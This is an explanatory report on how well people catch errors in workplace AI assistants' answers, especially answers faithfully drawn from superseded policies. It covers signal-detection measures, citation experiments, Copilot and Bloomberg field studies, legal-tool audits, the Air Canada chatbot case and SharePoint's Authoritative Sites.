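Here $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a rate into a position on a standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Three readers might do as follows:

| Reader | Bad answers flagged | Sound answers flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees ordinary links | 5 of 20 | 16 of 80 | 0.17 |
| Sees useful labels | 12 of 20 | 16 of 80 | 1.10 |
| Distrusts everything | 16 of 20 | 64 of 80 | 0 |

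The third reader catches the most bad answers, 80%, but also flags 80% of the good ones, so the flags don't help tell them apart. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which is about testing how well people work with AI, warns that a test that counts only the bad answers caught rewards this kind of suspicion.

A reader's readiness to flag is a separate quantity, the *criterion*:

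$$c=-\tfrac12\left[\Phi^{-1}(H)+\Phi^{-1}(F)\right]$$

It is 0.76 for the first reader and −0.84 for the third, and a lower number means a reader who flags more readily. The best criterion depends on how common bad answers are and what mistakes cost. With the costs used earlier, a needless check wastes 3 minutes and a useful one saves 57. A worker should then flag an answer if its appearance is at least

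$$\frac{80}{20}\times\frac{3}{57}\approx0.21$$

times as likely for a bad answer as for a sound one. That is a low bar. When a fifth of answers are bad, most are worth checking, and the first two readers flag far too few.

Measuring d′ takes many answers. Even with 100 answers, the 95% interval around the first reader's 0.17 runs from about −0.5 to 0.8. A reader who sees only four bad answers and catches them all has a hit rate of 100%, which makes d′ infinite. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of bad answers, which gives a hit rate of $4.5/5=90\%$.

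Few researchers report sensitivity (d′). Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, list 18 studies of how people deal with AI advice, and only one, a quiz with a polite or neutral chatbot, has sensitivity as its outcome. They also describe an experiment with 400 people in which a disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words and a format that only implied the answer each reduced overreliance in some settings, but mostly without making reliance more appropriate. This is roughly what one would expect if the interventions shifted people's criterion without changing d′.

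### What researchers planted

What a detection test can show also depends on the fault that people had to detect. The experiments covered so far fall into three groups:

- **A false answer.** The answer is wrong, and a good source would contradict it. Examples are the medical experiment with hedges, the fabricated texts about silk and matcha, and the screenshots that Warren and colleagues used.
- **A citation that doesn't support the claim.** The link is broken or leads to an irrelevant page, as in the experiments by Ding and colleagues and by Li and Aral. Park also varied whether citations matched the answer, in a pilot with six people.
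- **A faithful answer from a poor document.** The answer accurately repeats a superseded or unofficial record, and the link leads to that record.

The worker faces the third fault when the assistant answers "150" and cites the 2023 policy. It is the only one of the three that the worker can't detect by opening the source.

### False answers with accurate sources

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) ran the most informative experiment on the first fault, reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They first watched 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT to answer three factual or mathematical questions each. Participants ended up disagreeing with ChatGPT's first answer in 1 of 34 cases when it was right and in 4 of 13 when it was wrong. They were about as confident in the wrong answers they accepted (6.15 out of 7) as in the right ones (5.97).

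Participants then tried the same questions again with follow-up prompts, such as asking for sources or telling ChatGPT that it was wrong. They changed their final answer in only 3 of 47 cases, but their confidence rose in 19 and fell in 8. Checking sources seemed more useful. Across both rounds, people reached the right answer after ChatGPT gave a wrong one in 11 cases, and in 7 of those they had checked sources.

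In the main experiment, 308 people answered eight yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each came with a prepared AI answer, which was right half the time. The answer appeared alone, with an explanation, with three links, or with both. The links led to real, relevant and mostly accurate pages, even when the answer was wrong. Here, rejecting a wrong answer counts as a hit and rejecting a right one as a false alarm, and d′ is calculated from the group averages.

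| What people saw | Rejected wrong answers | Rejected right answers | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 21.8% | 32.8% | −0.33 |
| With an explanation | 17.2% | 21.8% | −0.17 |
| With sources | 31.8% | 26.6% | 0.15 |
| With both | 23.1% | 20.1% | 0.10 |

The negative values mean that people rejected right answers more often than wrong ones. This happened because the researchers kept only questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot answered correctly, so the false answer often seemed more plausible.

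Explanations led people to accept more answers, both correct and incorrect, mainly by making them more willing to accept any answer. Sources improved people's judgment, so they accepted more correct answers and fewer incorrect ones. This improvement was clearer when there was no explanation, perhaps because people see less reason to open a link after reading a full explanation.

Explanations may still be worth including. Adding an explanation to the sources raised the share of correct responses by 6.5 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 8.7 points when the AI was wrong. If those rates held elsewhere, explanations would increase correct responses overall for any assistant that is right more than about 57% of the time. But a company may care more about the errors it misses than about the total number of correct responses.

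People who opened a source were better at telling wrong answers from right ones. They rejected 37% of wrong answers and 18% of right ones, a d′ of about 0.57, whereas people who had links but ignored them had a d′ of about zero. Those who clicked may already have been more careful. People who opened a source under a wrong answer still accepted the answer 63% of the time. The sources were mostly accurate, so these people evidently often failed to find the relevant sentence.

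Some explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. According to the explanation about Brazil, more than two thirds of South Americans live there, but the populations it gave were 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. People rejected 30% of answers with such contradictions, compared with 17% of wrong answers with consistent explanations. Kim and colleagues didn't assign the contradictions at random, and only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers had one. No right answer had one, so the study can't show how often a contradiction would lead people to reject a right answer. Still, the result makes it plausible that a worker would notice "150 under the 2023 policy, 180 under the 2026 policy" more readily than a link to either policy.

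The sources in this experiment helped only because they were correct, which company records may not be. The researchers point out that poor sources might do harm by making an answer look more trustworthy.

### Documents, passages and explanations

*To Believe or Not To Believe*, by Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), also used false answers, but in a task closer to office work. An AI tool filled in a table about three articles on endangered animals, with entries such as where each study took place and what it found. The researchers replaced about 30% of the entries with plausible false ones, and 162 people marked each entry as correct or incorrect. One group had the full article, another had the three paragraphs that a keyword search ranked closest to the entry, and the third had an AI-written explanation of the entry.

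Overall accuracy was similar, at 86%, 83% and 81%, and the differences could be due to chance. The results look different when the two kinds of error are separated. The rates below are calculated from the published averages for accuracy and acceptance, assuming that exactly 30% of entries were false.

| Support | False entries caught | True entries rejected | d′ | Seconds per correct judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
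| Full article | 74% | 9% | 2.0 | 46 |
| Three paragraphs | 81% | 16% | 1.9 | 33 |
| AI explanation | 41% | 2% | 1.8 | 25 |

If 30 of 100 entries were false, people with the explanation would miss about 18 of them, compared with 8 for people with the article and 6 for people with the paragraphs. Yet d′ is nearly the same in all three groups. The explanation seems to have made people much more willing to accept an entry without making them much worse at telling true from false. This interpretation is tentative because, at a false-alarm rate of 2%, a change of one percentage point in that rate moves d′ by about 0.2 or more. Even if it is wrong, a company that loses an hour for each missed error would be far worse off with the explanations.

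The explanations were also one-sided. The researchers had told the model to justify each entry, true or false, but told participants that a different AI would check it. The model still objected to some false entries, and the researchers kept those explanations unchanged. Explanations that gave the case for and against each entry might do less harm. People who saw the explanations trusted the AI that produced the entries more than the other groups did (5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 and 4.3), though they trusted the explanations no more than the other groups trusted the article or the paragraphs.

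Hit rates were much higher here than in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, probably mainly because Irons and colleagues asked people only to judge correctness and dropped the responses of those who hadn't opened the supporting material. A worker rushing to catch a train has other things to think about and may not open the source. The form of support also mattered less for short facts, such as a location, than for lists and summaries, where the full article gave the best accuracy. A hotel limit is a short fact, so the retrieved paragraph would probably be enough to check that it matches the document.

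### Claims matched with evidence

Two other research groups built tools that show readers exactly which text an answer is based on. Neither group planted any faults, so there are no counts of faults that readers caught or false alarms they raised.

*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) split each AI answer into separate claims and matched them with claims in the source papers. Readers saw which claims had a match and which relevant claims from the papers the answer had left out. This second list is unusual. For a travel policy, it could show that an answer is incomplete because it omits the exception for expensive cities.

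The researchers tested the tool with 26 NASA scientists and engineers, who edited two AI-written texts of about 300 words on Mars missions. Each person used PaperTrail for one text and an ordinary interface, which linked sentences to source passages, for the other. Average trust in the AI was 3.68 out of 7 with PaperTrail and 4.22 without. But behaviour didn't detectably change. The researchers scored reliance as

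$$1-\frac{\text{number of words changed}}{\text{number of words in the longer version}},$$

after leaving out common words such as "the", and the averages were 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 without.

Time pressure was one reason, and more than half of the participants mentioned it. They had about 20 minutes per text, and the system took about 90 seconds to answer a new question. One participant wrote that the time limit made them depend on the AI more. Participants also found PaperTrail less usable than the ordinary interface, and some complained that it was cluttered.

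The score is another reason for caution. If a text has 150 words after the common ones are removed, someone who corrects its only wrong number scores 0.993, which looks like almost total reliance, while someone who rewrites good sentences for style scores much lower. The results therefore show that lower trust didn't lead to more editing, but not whether it led to better editing. Testing that would have required planted errors.

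Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran (2026), in *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing*, took a different approach with a system called BLIP. Given a document and an answer, it looks for a small set of sentences that meets two conditions:

1. The same model, given only those sentences, produces an equivalent answer.
2. Removing any one of the sentences changes the answer.

In tests on five sets of questions, the resulting passages averaged about 3% to 12% of the document. Eight people then rated how useful the passages were for judging answers about police reports, legal documents, scientific papers and company finances. BLIP's passages averaged 4.75 out of 5, compared with 3.1 for passages from an ordinary similarity search. Participants said BLIP's passages had the right amount of information in 82% of cases, compared with about 21% for the similarity search. When they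 had no passage, they searched by keyword and skimmed around 18 matches to find the relevant place.

These are ratings of usefulness, which may not predict whether people catch mistakes. A wrong answer also gets a neat supporting passage, since the passage only has to lead the model to the same answer. The second condition could be harmful when a document has been superseded. The sentence "Hotels: up to 150 per night" is enough to reproduce the answer, so BLIP would discard the cover page that shows the year. A company that used this method would have to add the document's date and status back.

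### Faithful answers from poor documents

No published experiment seems to have measured whether people notice that an accurate, properly cited answer comes from a superseded or unofficial document. The NASA participants were experts, but nobody gave them a bad source to find. The studies that Blanchard and colleagues list include medical students and management consultants, but in none of them is the error described as an accurate answer from an outdated record. Blanchard and colleagues also note that field studies of assistants provided by organisations, a category that includes employers' knowledge tools, are rare.

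In the nearest test, Łajewska and Balog showed 21 crowd workers pairs of answers to the same question and asked which they trusted more. The better answer drew on relevant passages, while the worse one drew either on passages covering only one aspect of the topic or on the model's memory. People chose the better answer in 84 of 300 comparisons without any explanation, and in 165 when a note truthfully described each answer's sourcing. They could also rate the two answers as equal, so 84 isn't necessarily worse than guessing.

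Improvement on that scale is encouraging, but the notes were very direct. According to one, the answer had "no traceable origin", and another listed important points that the answer might miss. Even then, people failed to choose the better answer in 45% of comparisons. Some preferred the worse one because it was clearer or more practical. In the part closest to the workplace problem, where the worse answer rested on incomplete passages, the note led people to switch to the better answer in 19 of 100 comparisons. Six people made three fifths of the judgements, so the totals could easily differ with another group. Incomplete passages also differ from superseded ones, because a reader can sometimes tell from the answer that half the topic is missing, whereas an outdated figure such as "150" looks complete.

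### An experiment that would fill the gap

A large company could test the third fault directly. Employees would carry out ordinary tasks, such as filling in a mock travel booking or leave request, with answers from the company's assistant. Each person would see 12 answers, all of them faithful to the document they cite:

- four from policies that the company has replaced;
- four from recent policies in force;
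- four from old policies that are still in force.

The last group is essential because without it, people could get a perfect score by rejecting anything old. That rule fails in organisations like the VHA, where staff must still follow many old policies.

The researchers would assign each employee at random to one of four displays:

| Display | Text beside each answer |
|---|---|
| Link only | Document title and link |
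| General warning | The same, plus "This information may be out of date" |
| True status | The same, plus a line such as "2023 policy, replaced in 2026" or "2019 policy, still in force" |
| Status with mistakes | As above, but with one replaced policy marked as in force and one valid policy marked as replaced |

If general warnings only make people more suspicious, the second display should change the criterion and leave d′ about the same. A true status line should raise d′. The fourth display would show how much harm a wrong status line does. A fifth display, for documents whose status nobody knows, would be worth adding.

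With 100 people per display, the experiment could reliably detect a difference in d′ of about 0.33, roughly a third of the gap between the first two readers in the opening example. The experiment would need somewhat more people if each person's decisions tend to be similar. A smaller company could begin with the first and third displays.

Blanchard and colleagues recommend measuring doubt, attempts to check, successful checks and reliance separately. Here, researchers would record whether employees open the document, whether they look for a newer version or ask the policy's owner, whether they find the current rule, and what they enter in the form. Someone who opens the 2023 policy, reads "150" and makes a booking has tried to check and failed, but a click count would record this as good behaviour. Researchers should ask people whether they doubt the answers only at the end, or only in a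 separate group, because asking after every answer would put people on their guard.

Mistakes also need to have consequences, or it would be sensible to skip the checks. It would be enough to pay a small bonus for each correct form and have each check take a few minutes. A short quiz some weeks earlier should identify which rules each employee already knows, since they don't need the assistant for those. A third of the answers in this design are bad, probably more than in most companies, and people who notice several early on may become unusually careful. The researchers could look for this by comparing how people handle the first few answers and the last few, or run a longer version in which bad answers are as rare as in the company's own records.

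## Field studies and audits of deployed assistants

No company seems to have published an experiment like that, but several organisations have studied the assistants their staff use. These field studies find faults that no researcher planted, in answers to questions people needed to ask. However, they seldom establish which answers were wrong.

### Bloomberg's assistant

The workplace assistant in *EvidenT* belongs to Bloomberg, the financial data and news company. In its one-month pilot, 55 staff asked about 4,000 questions. They liked the fluent answers but ran into three problems with citations:

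- **Invented links.** The assistant cited plausible web addresses that were not among the documents it had retrieved.
- **The wrong document.** The link worked, but the document didn't contain the text behind the answer.
- **Passages that were hard to find.** The document was the right one, but it was so long or badly organised that users struggled to find the relevant lines.

Bloomberg's researchers then built a system, also called EvidenT, that checks passages before the model writes its answer:

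1. Software sends the question to each of the company's document stores and collects the results.
2. A language model copies out the relevant passages word for word, with a link for each.
3. Software compares each passage $p$ with the document $d$ it links to, by calculating the share of the passage's five-word sequences that appear in the document:

$$\text{overlap}(p,d)=\frac{\text{five-word sequences in }p\text{ that also appear in }d}{\text{all five-word sequences in }p}$$

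4. If the overlap is above 0.7, the software keeps the passage. If it is lower but above zero, the software keeps only the matching part. If it is zero, the software looks for the passage in the other retrieved documents and corrects the link, or drops the passage if it finds no match.
5. The model writes an answer from the remaining passages, and the interface highlights the text behind each citation.

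Suppose the model copies "Hotels: up to 180 per night" but links it to the 2023 travel policy. Both five-word sequences in the passage contain "180", and neither appears in the 2023 policy, so the overlap is zero and the software moves the link to the 2026 policy. But if the model copies "Hotels: up to 150 per night" from the 2023 policy, the overlap is 1 and the passage goes through. The check tests whether the cited document supports the passage, so it doesn't catch text copied accurately from a superseded policy.

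The researchers tested the system on about 500 questions from the pilot, using versions of Meta's Llama model with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Experts had picked out documents sufficient to answer each question.

| Method | Cited at least one suitable document, 8B | Same, 70B | Cited a link it had not retrieved, 8B | Same, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Told to add citations | 52% | 73% | 31% | 18% |
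| Told to cite after every sentence | 47% | 71% | 54% | 23% |
| EvidenT | 77% | 93% | 0% | 0% |

Asking the smaller model for more citations produced more invented ones, perhaps because it had to cite something even for sentences that had no source. A simple filter could also remove invented links by checking them against the list of retrieved documents, so the rise in suitable citations is more impressive. Even when the models only had to copy text, the larger one gave the wrong link for 13.5% of passages and the smaller one for 24%, and the overlap check caught these errors.

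An answer counts as a success if it cites just one suitable document, so an answer that cited both travel policies would pass even if it gave the limit as 150. The system also doesn't recheck the final answer against the passages, so the model could still drop a hedge. The researchers report that nearly all the text matched the cited documents, but that comparison includes the copied passages, which had already passed the check.

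They also tried using a language model to judge whether passages were relevant, but its ratings had a correlation of only 0.3 with those of human experts. Many of the benchmarks described earlier use language models as judges. Bloomberg's material is unusually specialised, but a company should still compare a model's ratings with its own experts' before relying on them.

More than 200 staff later used the system over five months. Thumbs-up feedback was 28% higher than for the earlier assistant, relevance ratings rose by 19%, and 90% of users kept using it. The researchers warn that these are not causal estimates, because the search, the interface and the mix of users can also affect the results. They also don't give the starting level, so a relative rise of 28% could mean that approval went from 50% to 64%, or from 70% to 90%.

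### Workplace studies of Microsoft 365 Copilot

Several public bodies have published studies of Copilot, all based on trials in 2024 and early 2025. The product has changed since then, but how people check its answers may have changed less.

Staff seem to decide what to check partly by how familiar the material is. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (2026) surveyed 1,716 users and interviewed 19 for *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial*. Interviewees generally trusted answers based on internal or familiar material and looked harder at anything from the web or on a subject they didn't know. That trust makes sense for a summary of a meeting they attended, which they can check against memory. But an answer based on a superseded travel policy would probably also get little scrutiny, because the policy is internal and familiar too.

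*A Qualitative Study of User Perception of M365 AI Copilot* (Bano, Zowghi and colleagues, 2025) reports on 27 interviews at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. Users found the references in meeting summaries helpful, but one described references elsewhere as "a bit random". Checking and correcting Copilot's work often cancelled out the time it saved. Most interviewees said the user was responsible for any errors, which is reasonable only for errors the user can find. Some also mentioned the organisation's approval procedures.

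The IT staff who ran the CSIRO trial also did the interviews, which could have discouraged criticism. Only six of the 27 said Copilot had met their expectations, so this evidently didn't discourage much criticism.

For *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot*, the UK Department for Business and Trade (2025) asked 300 users whether they had ever seen Copilot present false or misleading information as fact. About 22% said yes, 43% said no, 11% weren't sure and 22% didn't answer. The department can't say why so many didn't answer. These figures don't measure how often Copilot was wrong, because the users who said no may have received only accurate answers or may have missed the errors.

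The department also watched six Copilot users and five colleagues without Copilot do some tasks. Copilot users summarised reports faster and more accurately. On data analysis in Excel, they were slower (25 minutes compared with 21) and less accurate (1.5 out of 5 compared with 2.7). Yet in their diaries, users estimated that Copilot saved them more than half an hour per data analysis task. The groups were far too small to measure Copilot's accuracy, but the mismatch is a reason to be careful with what users report about their own work.

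Overall satisfaction is also weak evidence of how well document search works. In the trade department's study, 72% of respondents were satisfied, but only 57 of the 1,424 uses they recorded were searches for existing information. Meeting summaries were about four times as common. For *Beyond Training*, Sahni and Chilton (2025) interviewed ten experienced Copilot users. Their 14 mentions of help with writing were all favourable, but seven of their 16 comments on finding or explaining information were negative.

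The wording of survey questions can mislead too. Schmidt, Petzolt and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Knowledge Work*, surveyed staff at Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. They rated Copilot's "reliability" positively, but the question was about whether the software ran stably, not whether its answers were true. On a scale from −3 to 3, an item about harm from incorrect output averaged about −2.4, which suggests that few respondents thought they had suffered any. But people can report only harm they know about. A worker who picks a worse hotel because the assistant gave the old limit of 150 may never find out that 180 was allowed.

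None of these studies seems to have counted answers based on superseded documents. Usage logs, such as those Counts and colleagues analysed, can't provide that count alone, because they contain what people asked but not which policy was in force.

### An assistant with a curated library

A company could avoid many bad records by letting its assistant search only approved documents. In *Learning from AVA*, Karnatak, Chatila and colleagues (2026) studied AVA, an assistant for policy researchers that searches only World Bank reports and links its claims to specific pages. A separate model scores how many of the claims are supported and whether the sources agree, and AVA declines to answer if either score is too low. More than 2,200 people in 116 countries took part in the 2025 study.

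At first the library held about 50 reports, and AVA declined 40% to 70% of questions. After the library grew to more than 4,000 reports in July, AVA declined fewer than 10%, with the same threshold for answering. An assistant's abstention rate therefore depends on its library as well as its threshold. The lower rate doesn't mean the additional answers were right, because extra text can also lead models to answer when the evidence is insufficient.

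Most of the 20 people interviewed welcomed an honest "I don't know", but some found it unhelpful or rude. One said they would "just go and use Google". Several wanted AVA to suggest a better question or another place to look. In a company, an assistant could say "I found no current travel policy, but the finance department sets the limits", so the worker would know whom to ask. A bare refusal might lead them to rely on a colleague's guess.

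Seventeen of the 20 participants gave the page-level citations the top score for usefulness, but they mainly checked claims that were surprising, counterintuitive or numerical. This is a sensible way to save time, but it could work badly for rules that have been replaced. Someone who has booked hotels at 150 for years would be surprised by the correct answer of 180, so they might check that answer but accept the outdated one without checking.

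Participants also trusted AVA because they trusted the World Bank. A curated library helps with authority, since every document comes from a known institution, but official reports can still contain outdated figures. Neither of AVA's two scores measures whether the figures are current, and several old reports can agree on outdated ones.

Karnatak and colleagues also ran a randomised comparison, which is rare in field studies. They gave immediate access to about four fifths of the people who registered and made the rest wait. In the final survey, people with access reported no more time saved than those who were waiting. The estimates were slightly negative, which could be due to chance. Only 364 of the 2,764 people who registered completed the survey.

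In the paper's abstract, regular use is instead associated with saving 2.4 to 3.9 hours a week. This estimate compares people who returned to AVA with people who used it once. The figures in the results table are smaller, at 1.8 and 3.3 hours, and neither is statistically significant at the usual threshold. People who found AVA useful were also more likely to return, so the comparison can't show that using it more saved them time.

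### Audits of public search tools

Auditors can compare an assistant's answers directly with its sources instead of relying on users' opinions. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested nine versions of public AI search tools on 303 questions in August 2025. Some versions were "deep research" modes, which search repeatedly and write long reports. Software split each answer into statements, and a language model judged whether each listed source supported each statement. The table gives the results for six versions.

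| System | Relevant statements that no listed source supported | Listed sources the answer never cited | Answers to debate questions that gave only one side |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, deep research | 12.5% | 0% | 54.7% |
| Gemini, deep research | 53.6% | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| GPT-5, web search | 58.9% | 51.7% | 69.7% |
| YouChat, deep research | 74.6% | 66.3% | 63.1% |
| Copilot, Think Deeper | 90.2% | 32.6% | 94.8% |
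| Perplexity, deep research | 97.5% | 57.5% | 63.1% |

The same company's model did far better in one mode than in another, so the technology does not make poor citations inevitable. All these versions are more than a year old, and current ones may be much better.

The highest figures are probably too high even for 2025. About 15% of the links were broken or behind paywalls, and the auditors left those sources out, so a statement supported only by one of them would count as unsupported. The judge's decisions also correlated only moderately (0.62) with those of human markers.

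Some of the figures are also hard to reconcile. Perplexity's answers had roughly six citations each, of which 58%, or three to four per answer, were accurate. But almost none of the roughly seven relevant statements per answer had support. Both can be true only if most of the accurate citations were attached to statements that the judge considered irrelevant to the question. The exact percentages are therefore less reliable than the general finding that unsupported statements were common in most of these tools.

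Sources that an answer lists but never cites could be especially misleading in a company. Suppose the assistant answers "150", cites the 2023 policy and lists the 2026 policy as another source. A worker who sees both titles might notice that the answer relies on the older policy, but might instead assume that the assistant had compared the policies and found that they agreed.

The one-sided answers came from questions such as why alternative energy can't replace fossil fuels. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues show that GPT-5's deep research mode could argue for either side of the same debate, depending on how they worded the question. A worker who asks "Why is the hotel limit still 150?" might get an answer that accepts that the limit is still 150, although the audit didn't test questions about company rules.

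DeepTRACE measures whether sources support an assistant's answers, but not whether those sources are current. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed study led by Stanford researchers, came closer to the problem of superseded records. In 2024, the researchers put about 200 questions to legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters and marked the answers by hand. Between 17% and 33% of each tool's answers were false or cited a source that didn't support them.

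One Lexis+ AI answer relied on the "undue burden" test for abortion laws from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the US Supreme Court overruled in 2022. *Casey* does set out that test, and courts once had to follow it, so a lawyer who checked only whether the case supported the answer would find nothing wrong. Legal databases already flag overruled cases, but a flag doesn't help if the model doesn't receive it or doesn't use it.

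The error rates combine several kinds of mistake, so they don't show how often the tools relied on overruled law. The researchers also included questions they expected to be difficult, such as ones with false premises, so the rates could be lower in ordinary legal work. Even so, this is some of the best evidence that an assistant can give outdated answers from a professionally maintained collection, and most companies maintain their files much less carefully.

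### Why good ratings can hide errors

Bloomberg's staff gave the new assistant better ratings, and 82% of the 118 AVA users in the final survey said its insights were accurate and trustworthy. These figures show that people liked the tools, but they can't show that people caught the errors. If users reject an answer only when they notice that it is wrong, the share of answers they approve is

$$U=1-es,$$

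where $e$ is the share of answers that are wrong and $s$ is the share of those errors that users notice. Three assistants might compare as follows:

| Assistant | Wrong answers per 100 | Errors users notice | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary links | 10 | 5 | 95% |
| More errors, but better hidden | 20 | 2 | 98% |
| Ordinary assistant with clear status labels added | 10 | 8 | 92% |

The second assistant makes twice as many errors as the first and gets a better rating. The third makes as many errors as the first but helps users notice them, and it gets the worst rating. A company that chose its design by thumbs-up votes would therefore remove the labels. In practice, users might like the labels for other reasons, such as saving time, so approval wouldn't always fall, but it is an unreliable measure of whether the labels work.

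User ratings can miss errors because people usually rate an answer just after reading it, before they could learn that it was wrong. Retention can also mislead, because people can keep using an assistant whose errors they never discover, or leave one that often admits it doesn't know. Bloomberg's 90% retention isn't comparable to AVA's 27% of users who came back for a second session, because Bloomberg's tool served employees at work and AVA served volunteers around the world.

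In Bloomberg's case, the test on 500 questions is better evidence than the ratings because it shows that the citations improved, whether or not users noticed. The ratings could have risen because the answers were better or because they looked better sourced. Experiments have found that answers with citations can get higher approval even when the citations are irrelevant.

A company can measure $s$ by combining its logs with an audit. It could take a random sample of 300 answers and ask the relevant policy owners to mark those that relied on superseded documents. If they marked 15, and users had given three of those a thumbs-down, the estimate of $s$ would be 20%, though with so few cases the true figure could be from about 7% to 45%. The estimate could also be too low, because many people who notice an error don't rate the answer. The company would therefore also need to look at what users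 did next, such as whether they searched again and which limit they used for the booking.

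## Incidents, product controls and source-grading systems

Errors rarely leave a public record unless someone notices them. Two led to a tribunal decision and a company statement, which show in more detail than a survey can how a wrong answer causes harm.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to an airline page that ruled out claims after a trip. Moffatt booked full-price flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back, applied within the 90 days and spent months trying to get a refund.

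In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Christopher Rivers found that Moffatt had reasonably relied on incorrect information from the airline's chatbot. Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have found the correct information elsewhere on its website. Rivers rejected this because the airline hadn't explained why the linked page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. Moffatt had no reason to know that one part was accurate and the other wasn't. Rivers also rejected the airline's claim that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot told people. Air Canada had to pay 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or 812.02 with interest and fees.

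The page the chatbot linked to didn't support its answer, which is the easiest kind of fault to find. One click would have revealed it, but Rivers still found it reasonable for Moffatt not to click. The link therefore didn't make the customer responsible for checking the answer. Opening the page would also have left Moffatt with two contradictory statements from the same airline, though many people would probably have believed the page.

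Moffatt did phone the airline on the day of the first booking to ask how large the discount would be. There is no evidence that the representative mentioned the rule about late claims. Someone can make a sensible check and still miss an error because they asked about something else.

The decision has limited force because, as Business Law Today notes, it doesn't come from a court and Air Canada gave the tribunal very little evidence. The airline didn't provide the contract terms it relied on or explain how the chatbot worked, so it's unclear whether the wrong answer came from an old version of the policy. The case also concerned a customer, so it doesn't settle whether an employer could refuse to reimburse a worker who booked a hotel on the assistant's advice.

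### Amazon's outdated wiki

An incident at Amazon came closer to the problem of bad company records. In March 2026, after several outages on its shopping site, Amazon said that one of them involved an engineer who had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

The wider role of AI in the outages is disputed. According to Fortune (2026), the Financial Times saw two versions of a document for an internal meeting. The first listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a pattern of incidents, and the second left this out. Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved code written by AI.

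Amazon calls the cause of that one incident "unrelated to AI", arguing that its systems let one team's mistake have a broader impact than it should have. That explains why the mistake spread, but not why the engineer made it. The wiki could have misled engineers without AI too, although an engineer who read it directly might have noticed an old date on the page. Amazon hasn't said whether the tool cited the wiki or how old the page was, so outsiders can't tell whether a date or warning would have prevented the outage. If the tool drew a conclusion that wasn't in the wiki, even a link to the right page might not have exposed the error.

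The potential harm from an error also matters. If a check takes 10 minutes and a mistake wastes 10,000 minutes of other people's time, then by the earlier calculation the check is worthwhile once the chance of error exceeds 0.1%. Probably no source label is reliable enough to get the risk below that, so changes of this kind need a second check regardless of the label.

### Microsoft's Authoritative Sites

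A company can also tell its assistant which records to prefer. In May 2026, Microsoft introduced a control for this in SharePoint, called Authoritative Sites. A SharePoint *site* is a collection of pages and files that might belong to the finance department or to a single project. Before this control, according to Office365ITPros' *SharePoint Online Gets Authoritative Sites* (2026), Copilot could not prefer one site's copy of a file over another's.

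Only a senior administrator can mark a site as authoritative, not the person who wrote the policy or the department that owns it. Microsoft limits each organisation to 100 marked sites and excludes employees' personal sites. At first administrators had to type a command to mark a site. Topedia Blog's *Authoritative SharePoint sites can now be defined* (2026) reports that since November they can also use a settings page. A change can take up to 72 hours to appear.

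Copilot prioritizes content from marked sites in its search results and chat answers, according to *MC1310687* (2026), Microsoft's notice announcing the feature. Microsoft doesn't publish how much extra weight this content gets. In Office365ITPros' test, results from a marked site came first in the search list, with a tick and the words "From your organization".

Users may not see that label in a written answer, though. Asböck (2026), in *Authoritative Sites in SharePoint*, found it in Copilot's search results but not in its chat. Microsoft may have changed this since. If it hasn't, the label can influence which policy an answer comes from without the worker being told.

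The label also wouldn't distinguish the 2023 travel policy from the 2026 one if both are on the finance department's site. Administrators can mark only whole sites, so everything on a marked site counts as trusted. Asböck points out that this includes false information somebody adds later. The label works like the source priors in source-aware reranking, which ranked both policies above the chat message but couldn't rank one policy above the other.

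Microsoft tells administrators to review their list regularly and remove outdated sites. This helps when a whole site is outdated, but not when only one page is. Microsoft also says a benefit of the feature is that users spend less time checking whether content is reliable. But if a marked site contains a superseded policy, the label would discourage a check that the worker needs to make.

SharePoint's older classic search offered more precise control. Administrators could mark individual pages as authoritative and mark addresses as non-authoritative, for example because they held outdated information. The newer feature has no non-authoritative mark.

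A company can work around the site-level limit by moving replaced policies to a separate archive site that nobody marks. It can then use a setting called Restricted Content Discovery to keep that site out of company-wide search and Copilot chat. But Microsoft makes an exception for users who have recently interacted with the content. A worker who opened the 2023 policy last week might therefore still get an answer from it, and is also more likely than most to find 150 familiar. Hiding the archive also makes old rules harder to find for people who need them, such as someone claiming expenses for a trip taken before the limit changed.

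Another option is to build a separate assistant for travel questions. Microsoft's *SharePoint Is Becoming the Knowledge Platform for Copilot* describes assistants that answer from selected sites, folders or files. An assistant that could read only a folder of current policies would not see the old limit, as long as somebody removed old policies from the folder whenever new ones came out.

### Who sees the label

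Only people with a paid Copilot licence get the extra ranking weight and the label, so two colleagues can get different results from the same search. A colleague without a licence may see the 2023 policy first, with nothing to show which site is official.

Copilot's search will reach more people from mid-January 2027, when the search boxes in SharePoint and in OneDrive, Microsoft's storage for personal files, start to use it. It can put a written summary with sources above the results. Mats Warnolf AB's *Copilot Search i SharePoint och OneDrive* (2026) warns that two colleagues may get different answers depending on their licences.

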